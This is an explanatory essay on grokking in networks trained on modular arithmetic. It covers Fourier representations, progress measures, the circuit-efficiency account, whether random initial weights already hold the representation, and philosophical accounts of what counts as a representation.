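If networks with different random starts learn the same type of representation, the cause must be something they share, such as the task, the architecture or the training procedure. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, show how much the task alone contributes. Adding a fixed number to every a shifts all the answers by that number but leaves the structure of the task unchanged. Unlike most other arrangements, a circle of evenly spaced points also looks the same after such a shift. Jeong and colleagues proved that only encodings built from complete group representations respect all such symmetries. For modular addition, these representations are pairs of cosine and sine waves.

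Gradient descent need not respect these symmetries, so 20 networks were also trained on S5. The smallest suitable encodings take up 16 of the 120 dimensions, and a random embedding has about 13 percent of its squared size in those 16. After training, the median share was 90.5 percent, although eight networks had only 33 to 58 percent and still generalized.

Random starting weights contain a little of every frequency, so all the networks begin with some of the components of the representation. The fact that they learn the same type of representation therefore doesn't by itself favor the view that training constructs it over the view that training selects it from what is already there.

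When p is prime, the task itself doesn't determine which frequencies a network learns. Multiplying every input and answer by the same nonzero number m turns a correct addition table into another correct one, because ma + mb = m(a + b). It also turns frequency 1 into frequency m, so the full table gives no frequency an advantage over any other. Only the random choice of training pairs and the random starting weights can therefore determine which frequencies are learned. He et al. trained on the full table, which removes the random choice of pairs, and found that the initial weights favor some frequencies over others within each neuron.

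On S5, the task narrows the choice much further, to two smallest encodings of equal size. The network learned the same one in all 20 of the runs by Jeong and colleagues, even when the other was stronger at the start, so ordinary variation in the starting weights did not decide the outcome. Deliberately changing those weights could still alter it. When Jeong and colleagues raised the other encoding's starting share to 15 percent of the embedding's squared size, the network learned that encoding in three of ten runs, and at 18 percent it did so in all ten.

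## When during training does the representation form?

In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, the Fourier algorithm mostly forms between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while the network still does badly on unseen pairs. Test accuracy jumps only afterward, as the network loses what it has memorized. The team found this by applying their account of the finished network to copies saved earlier in training.

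### Measuring a half-formed circuit

Test accuracy can't reveal a circuit that exists but doesn't yet determine the network's answers. Nanda and colleagues therefore defined progress measures, quantities that change smoothly during training and track a mechanism before it is visible in the network's behavior. Two of these are losses based on ablations they had performed on the fully trained network.

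Restricted loss is the loss computed after removing everything from the scores except a constant and the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies. If it falls, the Fourier algorithm is getting better at the task, even if the rest of the output still outweighs the algorithm's contribution.

Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. A memorized list of answers has no regular pattern, so it should consist of many weak waves, and removing a few of them should barely raise the loss. A low excluded loss therefore means that the network can answer its training pairs from memory. If excluded loss rises while ordinary training loss stays low, the network has come to rely on the key frequencies for pairs that it used to answer from memory. This comparison requires training pairs because memory doesn't help with unseen pairs at any stage.

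The team also tracked the Gini coefficient, both in the embedding and in the weights that connect the neurons to the scores. It rises as the weights concentrate on fewer frequencies. It describes only the weights, so it can't show how well the network performs.

### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

These measures divide the main training run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss | Gini coefficient |
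|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | stays high | falls | stays high | nearly flat |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | starts to fall | rises | stays high | rises slowly |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly | rises sharply |

During memorization, excluded loss falls along with training loss, so the network is fitting the training pairs without the key frequencies. During circuit formation, training loss hardly moves, but excluded loss climbs. The network still gives the same answers to the training pairs but increasingly computes them with the Fourier algorithm. The sum of the squared weights falls in this phase, so Nanda and colleagues suggest that weight decay drives the change. During cleanup, that sum drops much faster and the memorized material disappears.

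The team also calculated accuracy using only the key frequencies, and this rose before ordinary test accuracy did. For a time, then, removing the rest of the network's output would have let it answer many more unseen pairs correctly. The four networks with other random seeds went through the same phases. All five finished memorizing by around epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup happened at different times in each.

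### Why test accuracy lags behind

A half-formed circuit competes with the memorized solution, which gives confident wrong answers to unseen pairs. Suppose the memorized solution adds 5 points to the right answer for a training pair and 5 points to a wrong answer for an unseen pair, while the circuit adds 3 points to the right answer for both. The right answer then gets 8 points for the training pair but only 3 for the unseen pair, where the wrong answer wins with 5. If the circuit grows to 4.6 points and the memorized solution shrinks to 4.8, the network still gets the unseen pair wrong. A further small change, to 4.8 for the circuit and 4.6 for the memorized solution, makes it right. A slow shift in strength can therefore produce a sudden jump in accuracy.

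Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, simulated a competition of this kind. They replaced the network with two fixed lookup tables, a general one that was correct for every pair and a memorizing one that was correct for the training pairs but confidently wrong for the rest. Training could change only the strength of each table. The simulation reproduced the delayed fall in test loss when the general table was slower to strengthen but needed less weight for the same score. Test loss never fell when the general table needed more weight than the memorizing one, and it fell without delay when both tables could strengthen equally fast.

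The circuit's own growth may also speed up. Nanda and colleagues speculate that each part of a circuit helps little until the other parts work. For example, while the waves in the embedding are weak, improving the output weights barely lowers the loss, so their gradients are small. As the parts improve, all their gradients grow.

### What the circuit needs in order to form

Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without regularization. Excluded loss did not rise either, which suggests that the circuit never formed. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the circuit forms anyway and weight decay only uncovers it.

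With dropout of 20 or 50 percent instead of weight decay, all three runs at each setting grokked. An L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of each weight, never produced grokking. Nanda and colleagues suspect that this penalty concentrates the computation in a few neurons, whereas the Fourier algorithm requires it to be spread over many.

Whether and when the network generalizes also depends on the amount of training data. The network did not generalize within 40,000 epochs when trained on 10 or 20 percent of the pairs. It grokked when trained on 30 to 50 percent. When trained on 60 percent or more, it generalized without a delay but still learned the Fourier algorithm, so the algorithm can form without a long plateau.

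Changing the modulus had a similar effect. Modulo 53, 30 percent of the table is about 840 pairs, and the network generalized with a weight decay of 5 but not with the original setting of 1. Modulo 401, 30 percent is about 48,000 pairs, and the network generalized immediately at every weight decay Nanda and colleagues tried. They attribute both results to a short list of answers being easier to memorize than a long one.

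### Why the memorized solution gives way

In Varma and colleagues' theory, a circuit is efficient if it produces large scores with a small parameter norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). If two circuits fit the training pairs, weight decay favors the more efficient one, so training gradually strengthens it and weakens the other. The memorizing circuit is less efficient, but it dominates at first because the network learns it faster.

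A memorizing circuit must store something new for nearly every additional example, so it should become less efficient as the training set grows. The Fourier algorithm already gives the right answer to any new pair, so its efficiency should stay the same. At some critical training set size, the two should be equally efficient.

To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which a network can fit only by memorizing. They compared these with networks in which waves in a + b − c made up more than 95 percent of the size of the scores. As the training set grew, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to produce scores of a given size. In the other networks, the size of the weights needed did not depend on the amount of data, but it varied between random seeds, possibly because some sets of key frequencies are more efficient than others.

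The theory also predicts that a network that has already grokked will lose its ability to generalize if it continues training on a small enough part of its data, because memorizing then becomes the more efficient solution. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on the full table modulo 113 and then continued with subsets of it, in one series from 390 to 1,494 pairs. The subsets contained no new examples that could have overwritten the old ones. With small subsets, accuracy on the remaining pairs still collapsed, in some cases almost to zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100 percent.

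The collapse set in at almost the same subset size for every strength of weight decay. The theory predicts this because weight decay penalizes both circuits by the same rule, so making it stronger doesn't change which one is more efficient. Varma and colleagues also predicted that a training set near the critical size might lead to partial generalization. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly ended that way, and many others stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully.

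Efficiency doesn't explain everything, however. Starting from random weights, one network needed about 2,000 examples to reach a test accuracy of around 70 percent. Networks that had already grokked kept about the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. A network therefore needs much less data to keep the circuit than to learn it, which a single critical dataset size can't explain. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that the concept is oversimplified, and they leave open why the general circuit is slower to learn. Weight decay also can't explain the grokking that Power and colleagues saw without it, though Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself similarly tends to produce efficient circuits.

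*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) provides more direct evidence that shrinking the weights can be enough to form the representation. In five simulated runs, the network's parameter norm decreased while its training loss stayed at exactly zero. Test accuracy remained at chance for the first 500 steps and became perfect after about 2,000, and the embedding developed circles of equal size over the same period. Since there was no training error to correct, the pressure toward smaller weights must have produced both the delayed generalization and the circles.

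The length of the delay is also consistent with this explanation. Weight decay removes a fixed fraction of each weight per step, so the time the norm takes to shrink should depend on the logarithm of the ratio between its starting and final values. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) found such a relationship between the delay and the norms of the memorizing and generalizing solutions, for both modular addition and multiplication.

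Generalization depends on more than the size of the weights. Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, added a training objective that pulled together a transformer's internal encodings of certain pairs. One version grouped pairs with the same value of a + b, another grouped pairs with the same value of a − b, which requires the same waves combined differently, and a control grouped pairs at random. Within 50,000 epochs, 22 of 30 networks generalized with the a + b grouping, 14 of 15 with the a − b grouping, and none of 20 with the random grouping. Howe also forced 15 ordinary networks to follow the same changes in norm as the a + b networks, and none generalized.

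Howe concludes that the delay is the time the network needs to form the right features. The experiment shows that an objective requiring the wrong features can prevent generalization, but requiring the right ones did not reliably shorten the delay. The fastest network took 2,000 epochs instead of 5,500, but at two of the three strengths tested, the typical network was slower than without the additional objective, and all ten networks without it generalized. Holding the weight norm down made networks generalize a median of 8.6 times faster, although this does not specify which features to learn. The delay therefore seems to depend both on which features the network is forming and on how large its weights are at the time.

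### Waves that appear during memorization

In a smaller network, He and colleagues found signs of the representation even earlier. They trained a ReLU network on 75 percent of the table modulo 23, with a weight decay of 2. By step 2,200, when the network had finished memorizing, a single frequency had begun to stand out in many neurons, amid noise from other frequencies. He and colleagues describe the memorized solution as a perturbed version of the Fourier solution.

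This network could not yet generalize, even though its test accuracy was around 70 percent. It adds the embeddings of its two inputs, so it always gives the same answer to 3 + 6 as to 6 + 3. About three quarters of the test pairs were mirror images of training pairs, and the network got those right and all the others wrong. Memorization also happened in stages. By step 1,000, the network had learned the training pairs whose mirror images were also in the training set, but its accuracy on the remaining training pairs had fallen to zero. It learned those later.

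In the second stage of this account, minimizing the loss strengthens each neuron's leading frequency while weight decay shrinks the others. Test loss drops sharply, although the weights are still growing overall. From about step 10,000, the training loss is so low that weight decay dominates. The weights shrink, the last traces of the other frequencies fade, and test accuracy slowly approaches 100 percent.

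This differs from the timeline of Nanda and colleagues, in which the network doesn't use the key frequencies during memorization and the weights shrink while the circuit forms. The two networks differ in design, modulus and the share of data used for training, any of which could contribute to the discrepancy. The measures also differ. He and colleagues looked for waves in the weights of individual neurons, while Nanda and colleagues used restricted and excluded loss, which depend on what reaches the output. A neuron's weights can begin to resemble a wave well before that wave helps the network answer correctly.

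### Gradual growth or sudden reorganization?

Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, found that the most rapid change inside the network coincides with the rise in test accuracy. They trained a network with 48 hidden neurons on addition modulo 67. Every 2,000 epochs, they recorded which weights were largest and compared the list with the previous one using the Jaccard distance:

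distance = 1 − (number of weights on both lists) / (number of weights on at least one list).

Identical lists have a distance of 0, and lists with nothing in common have a distance of 1. If each list contains four weights and they share three, five different weights appear in total, so the distance is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. In the trained network, the distance peaked between epochs 16,000 and 20,000, when test accuracy was also changing fastest. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that the network acquires a good structure at that point and that this causes it to generalize.

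They also argue that smaller weights can't be the whole explanation. Pruning a grokked network and retraining the remaining weights from their original starting values greatly shortened the delay. Scaling down a full network's starting weights to the same norm did not have this effect.

The peak in the Jaccard distance is compatible with gradual circuit formation, because the distance measures the speed of change, not how much of the circuit exists. The distance also depends on a cutoff, so a weight can grow steadily for thousands of epochs and join the list only when it overtakes another. Cleanup alone could produce a peak, since memorizing weights would drop off the list as they shrank and others would replace them, even if those others had hardly changed. With 2,000 epochs between comparisons, it's hard to tell whether the reorganization precedes the rise in accuracy or accompanies it.

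However, the Gini coefficient that Nanda and colleagues measured supports part of the same conclusion. It rises most sharply during cleanup, so the embedding becomes sparse late, even though the key frequencies have been contributing to the answers for thousands of epochs. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) measured sparsity by counting the frequencies that are more than half as strong as the strongest one. In modular addition, this count fell as test accuracy improved. The representation is complete much later if it has to consist of only a few waves than if it only has to contain waves that help the network add.

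*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) challenges the gradual picture in a different way. It applies tests from physics that compare systems of different sizes to distinguish a true phase transition, like freezing, from a steep but smooth change. The results for modular addition strongly disfavor a smooth change. But these tests concern how behavior varies with system size, so a single network can still build its circuit gradually.

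### How much depends on hindsight

Nanda and colleagues needed to know the finished network's key frequencies to calculate restricted and excluded loss. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, researchers typically derive progress measures from a completed mechanism and then apply them to copies of the network saved earlier in training. Frequencies chosen because they ended up strong will always appear to have grown at some point, but not necessarily during the plateau, so the timing is still a real finding.

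Methods that don't require knowing the key frequencies in advance show similar timing. Nanda and colleagues calculated excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and took the highest value at each point in training, which gave broadly similar curves. Varma and colleagues instead added up the contributions of all the frequencies. In a randomly chosen run, training accuracy was perfect by step 200, and by step 1,500 the waves contributed more to the right answer's score than everything else did. Test loss began to fall only around step 3,500. Varma and colleagues warn that this method tends to overestimate the general circuit, because both circuits favor the right answer on training pairs and some of the memorized score can be counted as waves.

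These versions still assume that the network uses waves. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, showed that such an assumption can affect when the representation seems to form. Multiplication modulo a prime amounts to adding exponents, so the network's activity should look like simple waves if the answers are listed in order of their exponents. Sivasankar analyzed the same activity with the answers in exponent order, in numerical order and in random orders. In all 60 networks, organization showed up first in exponent order. Someone who knew only the numerical order would have dated it later.

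Part of that lead arose because even untrained networks scored higher in exponent order. After Sivasankar corrected for this, exponent order still came first in at least 16 of 20 networks for each prime. However, across multiplication and six other group tasks, memorization preceded grokking in all 179 networks that grokked, and its average lead was larger than that of any sign of organization. A quantity that rises before test accuracy may therefore be unrelated to the general circuit.

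A measure that doesn't depend on finding waves would avoid the problem. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) proposes one that makes no assumption about the form of the final features, but it still compares each stage of training with the features of the fully trained model. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) uses the critical dimension, a general indicator of representation quality that falls as the representation improves. In every combination of task and network tested, part of the fall came before grokking began, roughly 20 to 80 percent of it on training data and 5 to 50 percent on test data. The representation therefore seems to improve during the plateau even by a measure that doesn't depend on waves, though in some cases most of the improvement comes later.

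Gradual improvement doesn't show whether training builds the representation or strengthens something latent. In the simulation by Varma and colleagues, the general solution is a complete table from the start and training only increases its strength, yet the loss curves look like grokking. A weak wave in the starting weights could go unnoticed for a long time. If its strength starts at 0.001 and grows by 0.1 percent per epoch, it reaches 1 after about 6,900 epochs but is only about 0.03 after half that time. The growth of a wave that training had built from nothing could look almost the same.

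Restricted loss is especially bad at detecting a faint circuit. Even a perfectly formed circuit would have a loss close to 4.7, the value for random guessing, if its scores were tiny. Restricted accuracy is a better test because it depends only on whether the correct answer scores highest, not by how much. In Nanda and colleagues' main run, restricted accuracy improved during training, which counts against a complete circuit being hidden under noise from the start. Some of the circuit's parts could still have been there, such as waves at the right frequencies whose phases did not yet match.

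## Is the representation already there at initialization?

The representation is there at initialization in a weak sense. A random embedding contains waves of every frequency, and if it has enough dimensions, projecting it onto some pair of directions places all the numbers in order around a circle. But other pairs of directions give every other arrangement of the numbers, and almost all of these are useless for addition. On most philosophical accounts, a pattern counts as a representation only if it also plays a useful role in the network, and the waves play no such role in a random network.

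### Every list of numbers is a sum of waves

A single entry of the embedding takes one value for each input from 0 to p − 1, so before training it amounts to a list of p random values. As He and colleagues note for the starting weights of each neuron, any such list is exactly equal to a constant plus one wave of each frequency:

value at a = constant + Σₖ Aₖ·cos(2πka/p + φₖ), where k runs from 1 to (p − 1)/2.

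Each wave has a height Aₖ and a phase φₖ that we can choose freely. For p = 113, this gives 2 × 56 + 1 = 113 free choices, exactly enough to match 113 values. For p = 3, there is only one frequency, and the list 5, 1, 3 equals

3 + 2·cos(2πa/3) − 1.155·sin(2πa/3).

At a = 1, for example, the three terms are 3, −1 and −1, which add up to 1. Mathematicians call this kind of rewriting a change of basis. It doesn't change what the list contains, just as converting feet to meters doesn't change a length.

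Together, the waves of one frequency in all the embedding's entries even come close to forming a circle. Their cosine parts make up one vector in d-dimensional space, where d is the number of entries, and their sine parts make up another. As a varies, the two trace an ellipse, which is a circle if the vectors are equally long and at right angles. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space nearly meet both conditions. With 128 entries, as in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, the vectors' lengths typically differ by less than 10 percent, and their angle is typically within about 5 degrees of a right angle. An untrained embedding modulo 113 is therefore the sum of a fixed offset and 56 nearly perfect circles, and no single circle is visible because the other 55 obscure it.

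In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue that any of these circles could become part of the final representation, since all frequencies start roughly equal in strength. Their networks, trained modulo 59, initially had 29 circles and usually ended with three to five.

### Reading a circle off random numbers

In a wide enough embedding, a weighted sum of the entries can separate one circle completely from the rest. To extract the cosine of frequency k from an embedding with d entries, we need d weights that make the weighted sum for each number a equal cos(2πka/p). This gives p equations, one for each number, in d unknowns. If d is at least p, the random embeddings of the p numbers are almost certain to be linearly independent, so an exact solution exists. A second list of weights gives the sine. Ding and colleagues conclude that a perfect circle of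 any frequency is then available before training. The neurons in the next layer compute weighted sums of this kind, so they could use the circle without any change to the embedding. The transformer of Nanda and colleagues meets the condition, since d is 128 and p is 113.

Ding and colleagues tested whether this helps a network learn. They froze the embeddings at their random starting values and trained only the rest of the network, which had two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. They repeated this with different numbers of entries in the embedding. Test loss was sharply lower with more than 59 entries than with fewer, as expected from counting the equations for p = 59.

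After 10,000 steps, networks with 20 entries or fewer had a lower test loss than those with between 20 and 59. Ding and colleagues speculate that the narrow networks do better because they learn new features in their later layers, while those of medium width barely change their features and have too few entries to make up for it.

The improvement above 59 is the best experimental evidence that a random embedding already contains what the task needs, but a more modest explanation is that the next layer learns the circles itself. If d is at least p, a linear map can turn the random embeddings back into one-hot vectors, so the frozen embedding doesn't limit what the next layer can compute from each number, and that layer can do the job of an embedding. The experiment shows that a wide random embedding doesn't prevent the network from learning addition, which we would expect even if the later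 layers had to learn the circles from scratch.

### Looking at the start along the final axes

Eric Michaud, a co-author of the study by Ding and colleagues, compared the beginning and end of a single training run more directly. In a trained network, the numbers form a circle when plotted along the directions in which the embedding varies most. Michaud plotted the same network's untrained embedding along these final directions and found that the points already formed something like a circle. This suggests that training strengthened directions that happened to have useful properties from the start.

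To interpret this picture, we need to plot the initial embedding of another run along the same axes as a control. A cloud of random points looks roughly round from any direction, so a round outline means little unless the numbers are also in the right order. If the other run's embedding looks just as circular, we learn nothing from the picture about this network's initialization. If it doesn't, the final axes must be related to the particular random weights this network started with.

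Suppose that training only lengthens the two arrows of one frequency, in an embedding with 128 entries and p = 113. The final axes then point along those arrows. Along its own arrow, a wave has a squared size of about 128 units in the initial embedding, while every other component contributes about 1 unit through chance overlap. The chosen frequency would therefore account for about 54 percent of the initial embedding's variation along the final axes, compared with about 1.8 percent for the initial embedding of another run.

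This also explains why Ding and colleagues found that wider initial embeddings more closely resemble a circle at each frequency. They took the plane for each frequency from the embedding itself, so a wave's own contribution grows with the width, while its chance overlaps with other waves don't. Their measurement would increase by the same amount for a circle with the numbers in a scrambled order.

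With the learning rate and weight decay that Nanda and colleagues used, decay alone shrinks the contribution of the starting weights to about 1/22,000 of its initial size by epoch 10,000, so nearly all of the final circle comes from updates made during training. If a successful control confirmed a match with the starting directions, the match would show that these updates accumulated along directions the random weights had favored, not that the initial circle survived.

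### The same argument works for any other pattern

The change of basis treats waves as special only because we chose to look for them. We can measure how much of each pattern the random weights contain by their energy, the sum of their squares. If the weights are independent Gaussian numbers with equal variance, their distribution looks the same from every direction. Each of 113 mutually perpendicular patterns therefore holds 1/113 of the energy on average, whichever patterns we choose. A frequency consists of two such patterns, a cosine and a sine, so it holds

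2/113 ≈ 1.8 percent.

Any other perpendicular pair of patterns holds the same average share. For example, one pattern could be zero for every input except 17, and the other zero for every input except 80. The random weights don't favor waves over this pair, even though the pair doesn't help with addition.

Individual frequencies differ slightly by chance. In an embedding with 128 entries, the typical deviation is about 9 percent of the average, so most frequencies have between 1.6 and 1.9 percent of the energy. These small differences may influence which frequencies the network later uses, but they don't make waves as a class stronger than other patterns. Wang and colleagues raise a related objection to theories of training that start by breaking the weights down into waves. Such theories assume that waves are relevant to the task, which is part of what they should explain.

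Perfect linear readout doesn't discriminate between arrangements either. Ignoring rotations and reflections, there are 112!/2 ways to space 113 numbers evenly around a circle, or about 10¹⁸². Only 56 of them correspond to the frequencies of the Fourier algorithm. A random embedding with at least 113 dimensions contains directions that display every one of these arrangements perfectly. But to find the directions for one arrangement, we have to specify where each number should go, so the information about the arrangement comes from our choice of directions rather than from the embedding.

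We can distinguish an embedding with a circular structure from a random one by holding some numbers back. Suppose we choose directions that put 100 of the 113 numbers in the right places. If the embedding has a circular structure, the other 13 will also land in the right places, but in a random embedding they will land anywhere. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) applied a test of this kind to models trained on ordinary addition, using a linear map that places number embeddings on a circle according to their last digit. On the test data, the map identified the last digit with 84 percent accuracy for a model trained on nine-digit addition, but with only 11 percent accuracy for a model trained on three-digit addition, close to the 10 percent expected by chance. Training on addition therefore doesn't guarantee a circular structure.

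Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) studied the problem more generally in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* They passed pairs of numbers through a fixed set of random waves and then through a small ReLU network, and tested whether a linear formula could recover the original pair from the network's features. With about 100 features, the formula worked almost perfectly even if the ReLU network was untrained, so its success couldn't be used to tell a trained network from a random one.

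The trained and random networks differed in how much of their activity the two numbers accounted for. In networks with 1,024 features, the two strongest directions held 99.6 percent of the variance after training with weight decay, but about 25 percent before training. Kutluozen and colleagues also reversed the usual test by trying to predict the features from the two numbers. The numbers explained 99 percent of the variance in the trained network and about 20 percent in the random one. In the network trained without weight decay, they explained 78 percent, although the linear formula still recovered the numbers perfectly. How a network represents information thus depends on training conditions such as weight decay, even if the information is equally easy to recover.

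Researchers who study language models face the same difficulty. They often use sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into parts that may be interpretable. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that in many settings these parts received similar interpretability scores whether the transformer was trained or random. Other tests do show a gap, though sometimes a modest one. In *SAEBench* (2025), classifiers that read a model's internal activity reached 94 percent accuracy for a trained language model and 84 percent for a random one. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing trained networks with random ones. In modular addition, the random baseline can be calculated with simple arithmetic as 1.8 percent of the energy for each frequency.

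### What the random network lacks

A trained network differs from this baseline most visibly in that its embedding is concentrated on a few frequencies. In the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, only six of the 56 frequencies remained noticeable in the embedding after training. Before training, the five key frequencies together would have held about 9 percent (10/113) of the energy, the same as any other five. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that embeddings also concentrate on a few frequencies modulo 97, in transformers and in plain networks with either of two nonlinear functions.

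A random network also lacks phase alignment. At initialization, a neuron's input and output phases are unrelated, so its contribution can peak at any answer. With 512 equally strong neurons, these contributions mostly cancel. Their sum is typically about 4 percent of the signal that aligned neurons would produce, and it usually peaks at a wrong answer.

The products of waves are a less clear-cut case. A random ReLU neuron receives waves of every frequency at once, so its output mixes all of them. The useful products are only a small part of this mixture, which also includes useless combinations such as a wave of frequency 14 in a with one of frequency 35 in b. Nanda and colleagues broke the trained network's scores down into 12,769 possible combinations of patterns in a and b, and found that only 20 had a significant size, all of them products of two waves of the same key frequency.

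The weights that turn these products into scores must also match them. In the trained transformer, the ten patterns for the key frequencies account for almost all of the energy in the weights from the neurons to the scores. In random weights, they would account for about 9 percent on average.

In *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) showed that putting selected sines and cosines in the embedding before training helped networks generalize, but that the networks still needed weight decay and long training. They trained one-layer transformers on 30 percent of the table modulo 113. Without weight decay, no network passed 95 percent test accuracy within 50,000 epochs. With weight decay, eight of ten did, after an average of 28,550 epochs, compared with two of ten networks that started from random embeddings.

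The planted waves were also not necessary for fast learning. When Hampton and colleagues instead held the network's internal vectors and output weights at fixed lengths, all ten networks with random embeddings generalized, in an average of 1,240 epochs. Adding the planted waves reduced the average to 720.

The middle layers are the part of the network most plausibly ready at initialization. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) left the attention layers and hidden neurons of two-layer transformers at their random values and trained only the embeddings and output weights. With vectors of 1,024 entries, these networks typically answered every test pair correctly modulo 199, and their embeddings formed circles. Random attention layers and neurons can therefore supply the nonlinear step if training provides suitable embeddings and output weights. Zhong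 and Andreas conclude that some algorithmic abilities are present before training and that training finds an encoding that makes them usable.

The answer depends heavily on the network's size. With vectors of only 16 entries, the partly random networks scored 1.3 percent on the test pairs, while fully trained networks of the same width scored 97.2 percent. A large random network computes so many nonlinear combinations that some are likely to be useful, but a small one computes few.

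Zhong and Andreas also trained the wide networks with fewer adjustable parts. The table gives the median accuracy over ten runs. Random guessing would get about 0.5 percent.

| Parts trained | Training pairs correct | Test pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Output weights only | 47.9% | 0.4% |
| Embeddings only | 68.3% | 1.2% |
| Number embeddings and output weights | 100% | 100% |

The top row is hard to reconcile with any strong claim that the solution is already present at initialization. With a random embedding that has 1,024 entries for each of 199 numbers, some linear readout would produce a perfect circle of any given frequency. But the random layers after the embedding don't perform that readout, and training the output weights didn't make up for it. Ding and colleagues had better results with frozen embeddings because they trained the layers after them.

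### What it takes to have a representation

Whether the initial waves count as a representation also depends on how we define the word. On the least demanding view, a state represents whatever it carries information about. The random embedding meets this standard because each number has its own embedding, which determines the number's angle at any frequency without error. But it determines every other fact about the number just as well, such as whether it is prime or its position in a scrambled list.

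Training doesn't add any information about the input. The initial embedding already gives each number its own code, as the trained embedding does, and no code can do more than identify the number. If carrying this information were enough to count as having the representation, the network would have had it from the start, and acquiring it couldn't explain why the network learned to add.

On a stricter view, a network represents information only if its later parts use it, and merely affecting the output doesn't count as use. If we remove frequency 14 from a random embedding, every score changes a little, but the changes have no systematic relation to the right answer. In the trained transformer, removing the same frequency from the scores damages performance because the network relies on the wave's relation to the sum. The key frequencies meet this standard before test accuracy jumps, because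 during circuit formation the network already depends on them for its training pairs.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea develops this idea in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) with two requirements. Internal states must have a relation to the world that the system can exploit, and exploiting it must help explain how the system performs a task. The relation can be a correlation or a structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among the things they stand for. For example, turning by a fixed angle on the circle corresponds to adding one.

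Philosophers have long recognized that structural correspondences are easy to find, because one can match a large enough set of states to almost any structure. The 10¹⁸² arrangements in a random embedding are an extreme example. Shea therefore counts a correspondence as a representation only if later processing is sensitive to it. At initialization, the nearly perfect circle of frequency 14 has the right structure, but the rest of the network doesn't combine its angles in any way that tracks the sum. After training, the network does combine them in such a way, so the structure explains how it gets the answer right.

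Shea also requires that the system have the function of performing the task. The system must produce the outcome reliably across a range of conditions, and something like natural selection or learning from feedback must have stabilized that behavior. A randomly initialized network gets about 1 percent of the answers right and has not yet been shaped by feedback, so it fails both requirements, which a trained network meets.

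Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), gives even more weight to a state's history. He calls a state an indicator if it reliably depends on some condition in the world. A metal strip that bends as it warms indicates the temperature even in a drawer. If someone installs it in a thermostat, it acquires the function of indicating the temperature and can perform that function badly. According to Dretske, learning can give internal states such functions without a designer. If learning connects a state to behavior because the state indicates a certain condition, the state acquires the function of indicating that condition. It then represents the condition and can misrepresent it.

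The random waves are like the strip in the drawer. A wave of frequency 14 depends reliably on the input, but no connection in the network exists because of this. Because the wave tracks the input's position on the circle, using it lowers the loss, so gradient descent strengthens the weights that use it during training. This closely resembles what Dretske calls recruitment. On his view, then, an indicator can be present from the start even though the representation is new.

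Gromov's network adds correctly without any training because its weights come from a formula. Shea and Dretske would probably classify it differently. Shea accepts deliberate design as a source of functions, so the network's waves could qualify as representations. For Dretske, the waves would get their function from the designer, as the strip in a thermostat does, so the function would not belong to the network itself. On both accounts, an ordinary random network would have no representations, because it has neither a designed solution nor a history of learning.

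Dretske's account fits the trained network less well in one respect. In his standard cases, the indicator already exists and learning changes only what it controls, whereas gradient descent also changes the indicator. Ding and colleagues tested an extreme case by removing all but one frequency from the initial embedding. Training restored some of the missing frequencies, and the network ended up with four circles. It could not have recruited those frequencies from the initial embedding, but they were still present at the start in the random output weights, which contained waves of every frequency.

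## Do the initial weights decide which frequencies win?

The initial weights strongly influence which frequencies a network ends up using. Frequencies that start stronger survive more often, and researchers can save or eliminate a frequency by changing its initial strength. In a simplified network, small initial differences within a neuron provably grow until one frequency dominates. But the choice of training pairs can also affect the outcome, and the proof doesn't cover the conditions under which networks grok.

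### Three explanations of how circuits form

Gradient descent should have trouble finding a circuit whose parts are useful only together. Nanda and colleagues illustrate the problem with a circuit that language models use to continue repeated text. If a text contains "Mary Jones" and later "Mary" again, the circuit predicts "Jones" next. One attention head records, at each word, which word came before it. A second head, called an induction head, finds a place where the recorded word matches the current one and predicts the word at that place. Neither head can do this alone, and neither exists at the start of training, so improving just one should hardly lower the loss.

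In an appendix, Nanda and colleagues consider three explanations for how circuits form. Circuits might develop step by step, with one part useful from the beginning and others building on it. Alternatively, the weights might change at random until they happen to form a rough version of the circuit, which gradient descent then improves. Under the third explanation, which borrows the term "lottery tickets" from research on pruning, the random initial weights already contain rough fragments of many circuits. The gradients on a useless fragment point in no consistent direction and cancel out over time, while those on a useful fragment add up and strengthen it.

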